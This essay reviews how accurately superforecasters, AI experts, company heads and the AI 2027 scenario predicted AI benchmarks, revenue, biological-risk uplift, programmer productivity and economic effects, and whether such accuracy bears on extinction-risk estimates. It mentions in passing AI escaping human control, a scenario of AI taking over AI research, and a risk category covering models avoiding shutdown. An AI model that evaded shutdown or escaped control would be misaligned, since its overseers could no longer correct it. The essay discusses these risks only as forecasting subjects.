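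The risk estimates also changed little when the forecast dates changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimates of extinction risk stayed the same. The mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Someone who thinks humanity needs time to learn how to control advanced AI should have become more worried when the expected date moved closer. Either most respondents do not think the time available matters much, or they answer questions about risk without considering their own forecasts of progress.

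The researchers' forecasts could be steady across surveys and still be wrong. Their date for solving a famous mathematical problem was 2050 in one survey and about 2054 in the next, and both dates were more than twenty years too late. This shows that hundreds of specialists can share a mistaken expectation about their own field, but readers can't infer from it whether to raise or lower the same people's risk estimates. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, but an AI that is skilled at mathematics won't necessarily tend to escape human control, and AI could also help with safety research.

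## Tournaments and standing panels on AI progress

AI Impacts paid its respondents the same amount whatever they predicted. Forecasting tournaments and standing panels usually pay partly for accuracy, and their organisers write rules in advance for deciding each outcome. They also ask AI specialists and superforecasters the same questions, so readers can compare the two groups directly.

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran some of the first forecasting contests on AI progress between 2021 and 2023. Forecasters predicted scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both greatly underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics competitions. Predictions by Steinhardt and by Metaculus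 users were among the best calibrated. Superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament is best known for its estimates of the risk of human extinction, but participants also answered many questions about the next few years.

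*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated again and revised their answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds that participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and earn rewards for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

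By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute audited them. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
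| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than both groups expected on all four questions. The experts assigned the actual results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each one below 50%.

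This lead did not make the experts more accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups across the 38 questions was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters on two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

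The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI. The AI experts may have known something useful about their field. Alternatively, specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in whatever they study, which happened to be a good guess for AI. The audit cannot separate these explanations, because different experts specialised in each subject.

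Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and predicting no change is hard to beat on those. The same rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, so a tie with it across all the questions is weak evidence of how well people can foresee rapid change.

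Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, because one person's overestimate offset another's underestimate. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, but they did not beat the trend rule. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile of the tournament. Knowledge or practice therefore clearly helped to some extent.

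### A standing panel of experts

A single tournament cannot show how forecasters react to new evidence over several years. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to survey every month for at least three years. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and researchers at policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The second survey included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

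The organisers listed about 4,000 potential experts in the four fields, and about 7% of them had completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the lists, and their main conclusions did not change. Reweighting can correct for a shortage of, for example, young computer scientists, but not for a shortage of people who consider AI overrated, because nobody knows the views of the people who did not respond.

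For many quantities, panel members give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. If they are well calibrated, about half the outcomes should fall between those two percentiles. Before they answer, they see past data and how the question will be resolved. Their pay depends partly on a proper scoring rule, which rewards them for stating what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

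Some outcomes, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), are hard to define. For these, the Forecasting Research Institute asks forecasters to predict what panel members will say at a later date. This guarantees an answer, but it means forecasters are predicting other people's opinions. The institute revised its first report after a reader found an error in the framing of one such question, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

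In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. The public expected less progress than either group. Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar answers on average, but individuals disagreed widely. Most panel members expected much slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

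### What happened to the panel's forecasts

The table compares median forecasts from several of the panel's surveys with later events. Most of the outcomes come from Todd's October 2026 comparison.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts: 75% in 2030. Public: 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
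| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5. Public: 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | Experts: 60% chance | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution in September 2026 |

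All five results came sooner than the median forecasts implied, but they are not equally strong evidence of error. The FrontierMath score passed the experts' 2030 figure more than three years early, by which time the benchmark had changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had made its problem impossible to answer correctly, a perfect system could have scored only 58% on the old version. The corrections may therefore have raised the scores, although AI still had to solve nearly all of a very hard set to reach 94%. Respondents to a separate AI Digest survey forecast more accurately. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the result as 40.7%.

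The programming forecast rests on a small test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the latest set of problems, but a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15, so the model had solved five. A system that solves 20% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five of 15 about 16% of the time, so luck could explain much of that result. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would mean eight correct answers on a set of 15. The same system would solve at least eight less than 1% of the time.

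METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. The longest for any model was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. Less than three weeks later, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel's members had expected only slightly more progress than that by the end of the year.

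The Millennium Prize forecast is harder to judge, because an event given a 60% chance of happening by 2040 may well happen early. If the experts thought it equally likely in every year, their forecast implied a chance of about 6% in the first twelve months. The result is therefore surprising, but it does not prove that the experts were badly calibrated. They were still much closer than the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024, although the panel's question was easier.

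### How members changed their minds

In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. The question uses a ten-point scale devised by statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

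The superforecasters moved twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups roughly halved. One would expect this if the superforecasters had been more surprised. But most participants changed little. About 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than that. Small changes may be reasonable, because AI can reach a benchmark score years earlier than expected without becoming as important as electricity.

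The same survey shows that superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts. Asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. AI had reached 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 doublings. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had recently estimated that METR's measure was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate AI would reach eight hours in early 2027, so all three groups were forecasting a marked slowdown. They may still be right, but their forecasts for the end of 2026 also implied a slowdown, and it had not happened by May.

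Individual forecasters have also changed their minds about AI's ability to forecast. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville argued that language models might be the wrong tool for predicting political and social events. By August 2026, de Neufville thought they were close to the best human forecasters, partly because they had begun to solve open mathematical problems. In July, the institute had announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark.

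### Company leaders

Heads of AI companies gain from high expectations, which attract investors and staff, but they also see systems before the public does. Todd judges that they were the main group to overestimate AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026, though only slightly. Todd estimates that a reader who took a company head's prediction of "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been quite accurate.

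Lists of famous predictions give a worse impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026, counting four as misses. Three of the four came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The website collects what it calls the loudest predictions, so they are not a fair sample. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. Under Todd's rule, some of those delays would be normal.

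The grading of Altman's prediction shows how much a forecast's grade depends on the judge. *AI 2027* similarly predicted that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", and its authors later graded that passage as fairly accurate.

In early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI within five years. This is their most important prediction, and critics cannot call it wrong until 2030. Their near-term record is a reason to take their dates seriously, but it provides almost no evidence about their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which concern what AGI systems would do once they exist.

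### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its many dated numbers make it unusually easy to check, but it is not a set of probabilities. The authors described 2027 as the single most likely year and said that their median dates were later. Progress that matched those medians would be slower than the scenario, so falling behind the scenario does not by itself show that they were too optimistic about the speed of progress.

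In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual events (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). For each quantitative prediction, they estimated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. If the scenario allowed 10 months for a change that took 15, the pace was 67%. Their overall estimate was roughly 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse guide. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90% and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

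A single percentage hides large differences between predictions. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Revenue later moved further ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion.

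The result for METR's time horizon depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error. The forecasters disclosed this themselves and put their data in a public spreadsheet. Still, people who grade their own forecasts have to make many such choices, and an outside auditor might make them differently.

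Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their dates earlier several times. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI agents had improved at coding faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an AI able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing AI at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They calculate that, if METR is right, AI is five months ahead of the scenario in speeding up its own development.

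Three revisions in the same direction within a year may mean that even these forecasters reacted too slowly, as economists did before recessions. Three revisions are too few to be sure, and the last depends heavily on one uncertain estimate.

### Who was closest

Todd ranks company leaders and the *AI 2027* scenario as most accurate, followed by AI experts, with superforecasters and the public last. This order broadly fits the results on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament and in Steinhardt's contests. However, superforecasters and experts gave almost the same forecast for METR's time horizon in 2026.

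Todd is also one of the people being ranked. Todd joined the expert panel in August 2025 and had argued that March that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that nearly everyone was too cautious helps vindicate that article. Three of Todd's panel forecasts gave ranges that contained the outcome, but Todd openly reports that the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, predicted much slower progress than occurred. A larger problem is that the groups did not all answer the same questions. Company leaders made public remarks, *AI 2027* told a story and the panel gave numerical ranges, so the ranking is not based on a common score.

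### One error or many

The misses on AI progress may not be independent, so listing them one by one can make the forecasters' record look worse than it is. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of those probabilities, about 1 in 32,000, which would discredit the superforecasters' view of AI. If they all depended on whether language models kept improving quickly, the chance could be as high as the smallest of the four, 2.3% or 1 in 43, which would make the misses an ordinary bad surprise.

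The experts' lead over the superforecasters shrinks in the same way. The experts' four probabilities multiply to about 1 in 500, which is 65 times the superforecasters' product, so the results would favour the experts by that factor if they were independent. With full dependence, the chance of all four results occurring is at most 8.6% on the experts' forecasts and 2.3% on the superforecasters', a factor of less than four.

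A standard formula shows why adding more benchmarks hardly helps. If *n* errors vary equally and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average contains as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, five misses count as 1.19 independent ones and fifty count as 1.24. Nobody has measured the true correlation for AI forecasts, but it is probably high, because the same few models set the records on most benchmarks and also earn the revenue.

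Todd's explanation of the recent misses supports this. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends, and that one judgement made several forecasts too low. Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who treats the first rise as a gain of two percentage points will expect a score of 10% to reach only 12%.

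Forecasters underestimated AI progress in Steinhardt's contests and in the 2022 tournament, and the speed-up of 2024 cannot explain this because both sets of forecasts came earlier. They therefore seem to have made the same kind of mistake two or three times, even after the results of earlier contests were available. This is stronger evidence than a single bad year, but much weaker than the number of benchmarks they misjudged suggests. It is some reason to expect AI capabilities sooner than panels predict, as long as the measured trends continue. The hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts are a reason not to apply the same correction to every technology.

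Successes can also share a cause. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the people with the best records on AI capabilities earned them largely by taking steady exponential trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. That one good decision can make a forecaster right about a dozen benchmarks. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, but it also predicted that the internet would split into ideological camps and warned of a larger surge of AI propaganda than occurred. *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. Trends in benchmark scores don't help forecasters predict such outcomes, or how governments would respond to a dangerous AI system.

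## Forecasts of AI's dangers and practical effects

Benchmark scores measure what an AI system can do in a test. AI risk estimates are about harm, which also depends on how people use AI, how well it works outside tests, and what others do to prevent damage. Only a few resolved forecasts concern outcomes closer to harm than benchmark scores. They cover the risk levels a developer assigned to its own models, how much AI helped novices in a laboratory, and AI's effects on work and the economy.

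### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Epoch AI worked with the survey's organisers to compare the answers with the outcomes.

The respondents differed from the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, while AI Impacts' combined forecast from 2023 was 2047. Three-quarters put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%, while 38% of AI Impacts' respondents put it at 10% or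 more. The results describe people who follow AI closely and worry about it.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
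| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but the median forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. Some respondents wrongly predicted that developers would avoid publishing high scores on it because these would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts were partly about what companies would disclose.

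At least one of the good results was partly due to luck. The median forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the outcome, but while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which greatly raised the record score. The median answer was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the errors partly cancelled out.

AI Digest also asked about danger, using the risk levels (low, medium, high or critical) that OpenAI assigned to its own models under a framework it published in 2023. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown. Both levels rose. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to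 high, but it did too. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people without specialist training. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

A forecaster who gave those three probabilities would have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions about one company are far too few to show that the respondents were badly calibrated. The outcomes were also the company's decisions about its own products. A "high" rating means the company thinks a model could help someone cause serious harm, and the company can give that rating without anyone being hurt.

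Respondents did worst on revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of the year-end total of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The standing panel's superforecasters also underestimated revenue the following year.

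Some respondents also gave 80% ranges, which contained the outcome 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 70% for Cybench, but only 58% for revenue. These figures are weak evidence of overprecision in general, because respondents were all predicting the same outcome on each question, so one surprise could make many ranges wrong at once. They do show that revenue surprised respondents more than any of the benchmarks did.

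As a group, respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for AI but overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Some expected job losses and safety concerns to make technology a leading political issue in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on practical effects than on benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

### Two opposite errors about biological risk

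For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of specialists on a test relevant to biological risk. Most expected this to happen after 2030. The study reports that an OpenAI model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

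The participants also estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI had reached that milestone. Someone who held both views must have given the milestone at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk accounts for the full 0.3%. Once AI reached the milestone, that person's estimate should have risen fivefold. A forecaster who underestimates AI's capabilities can therefore greatly underestimate the risk, even if they are right about what those capabilities would lead to.

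A later experiment cast doubt on how much such test results matter in practice. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters had expected.

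| Median forecast of the share who would succeed | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI made no statistically significant difference to novices' success in the trial. About five novices succeeded without AI and about four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. But the result is hard to reconcile with the median forecast of 27%, which would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group.

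Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, although the groups were small. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI, perhaps because the work had become easy for them. This seems to have been their main mistake, because they and the superforecasters expected similar help from AI. The virologists' median forecast was 10 points higher with AI than without it, and the superforecasters' was 8 points higher.

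When the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The initial 0.3% matches the median expert's answer in the earlier study, although AI had since reached the milestone that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The second study had a different panel and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so the match doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it is a reason to doubt that when a hypothetical event comes true, people will revise their estimates as much as they said they would.

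### Experts' forecasts of programmers' speed

Experts also overestimated AI's practical benefits in programming, where it already scored well on benchmarks. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict how AI would change the time experienced open-source programmers took per task. The economics experts predicted a 39% reduction, the machine learning experts 38%, and the programmers themselves 24%. The programmers instead took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

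The experts had detailed information about the trial and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast, so carelessness is not a very convincing explanation for their error. They may have had the wrong reference class in mind. Two earlier experiments with simpler or more artificial tasks had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, but the programmers in METR's trial knew their projects extremely well, and the AI tools of the time often lacked the unwritten knowledge needed to work on them.

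Even after the trial, the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. People's impressions of how much AI helps them are therefore a poor substitute for measurement. If an audit had used those impressions as the outcome, the programmers' forecast of 24% would have looked roughly right, and the experts' forecasts would have looked too high but in the right direction.

The slowdown probably did not last. METR (2026) ran a second experiment starting in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, but the true benefit was probably larger than the estimates, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back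 tasks for the same reason. METR considers it likely that AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

Later evidence mostly points the same way, though none of it repeats the original comparison. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between impressions and measurements, reported the smallest gains. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which people using a newer AI model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older one. Everyone in the pilot had AI, so it measures progress between models, not the benefit of using AI over working without it.

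METR also tentatively attributes about 80% of a recent acceleration in AI development at Anthropic to help from AI, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check this estimate.

The experts' forecast of a large speed-up may therefore have been too early rather than completely wrong. But faster coding does not necessarily produce more finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which programmers who used AI wrote much more code than those who did not, but did not release proportionally more new software.

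### Forecasts of growth and employment

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd judges that they were right. They underestimated how much people would use AI. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

The correct forecast that AI would have no large effect on the economy is only weak evidence of skill, because large economies seldom change dramatically in a year or two. People also had different reasons for making it. Some wrongly expected AI to improve slowly. Others, including Todd, expected AI to improve rapidly but most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. The outcome so far fits the second view better, but both groups get the same credit for the forecast.

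Some workers may still have been affected, despite the lack of a large overall effect. In the occupations most exposed to AI, one American study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts that can be checked in 2030 and 2050. Their sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organisations, and 38 superforecasters. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, slightly above the recent rate of 2.4%. The median economist also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 61%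 at the start of 2030, partly because the population is ageing.

Economists made these modest forecasts even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance that AI would make moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the moderate case, AI could do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. The economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of energy and chips could slow the spread of AI. If AI progressed rapidly, surpassing humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of 3.3% a year over the same period.

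These economists could repeat the mistake of the forecasters who missed recessions and booms by predicting outcomes too close to normal. They could also be right that adoption takes decades. Comparing their 2030 forecasts with what happens will provide some evidence, especially if AI capabilities advance as quickly as in the rapid scenario.

Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy more because they expected highly capable AI to have different economic effects than because they expected it to arrive at different times. If the same is true of AI risk, most of the disagreement would remain even if experts agreed on when AI will reach each milestone.

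### How few resolved forecasts concern harm

AI Digest's survey shows how hard it is to find a question about harm that will resolve soon. The organisers wanted to cover dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control, but none of their 11 questions measured harm by victims, financial losses or incidents. Five were about benchmark scores, four about OpenAI's risk levels, one about revenue and one about public opinion. The biological-risk milestone was also a capability, and the two trials measured whether AI helped people do their work.

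The estimates of a major epidemic in 2028 do concern harm and have a date, but the outcome will probably be very weak evidence of who was right. As with extinction, the absence of an epidemic would barely favour a forecaster who said 0.3% over one who said 1.5%. If an epidemic happens, investigators may be unable to establish whether people caused it, let alone whether AI helped them.

Forecasts of smaller and more frequent harms would be more useful. Forecasters could predict, for example, the yearly cost of AI-assisted fraud or the number of serious cyberattacks in which investigators find that AI played a part. Scoring these forecasts would require consistent records and rules for deciding when AI was responsible. Such harms are very different from extinction, but the forecasts would test whether people who foresee a capability can also foresee the damage it does.

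Until such forecasts exist, forecasters' errors on the most closely related questions do not justify simply raising or lowering AI risk estimates. Forecasters often underestimated what AI could do and how much people would pay for it, but overestimated how much it would help programmers and laboratory novices in 2025. Raising every estimate of danger because AI did better on benchmarks than forecast would have made the forecasts for the laboratory trial even less accurate.

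## Whether short-run accuracy shows who is right about extinction

Because so few resolved forecasts concern harm, a reader choosing between high and low estimates of AI risk might look at who made them. If the people who were most accurate on ordinary questions also agreed about extinction, that would be a reason to adopt their figure. Readers can check this in the results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the same people answered both kinds of question.

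### The tournament's estimates

The table shows the median answers on AI, from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction meant the world population falling below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
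| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight for extinction by 2100 and by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030. They therefore disagreed about when the danger would come as well as how large it was.

These are the medians after months of debate. The superforecasters had started at 0.5% and the AI experts at 6%, according to Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The experts' median therefore halved, and the gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger puts little weight on the change, partly because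 news about AI safety during those months may have caused it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group substantially changed the other's forecasts.

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. According to Karger, there was also selection in the other direction. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and some of the most worried experts may have felt they had no time for a four-month exercise.

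People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. An AI risk estimate may therefore partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, and knowledge of AI would do little to correct that view.

### The missing correlation

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute audited the 38 resolved questions and compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

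This result rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one. A correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant with all 169 participants, and about 0.36 among the 30 or so AI experts alone. Accuracy scores also contain a good deal of luck, which weakens any correlation with them. If luck caused three-quarters of the variation in the scores, and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates was 0.3, the expected correlation in the data would be 0.15. A study of 169 people would fail to detect it about half the time.

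Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and the results on those largely reflected a single surprise, so a forecaster could score well overall without understanding AI better than anyone else.

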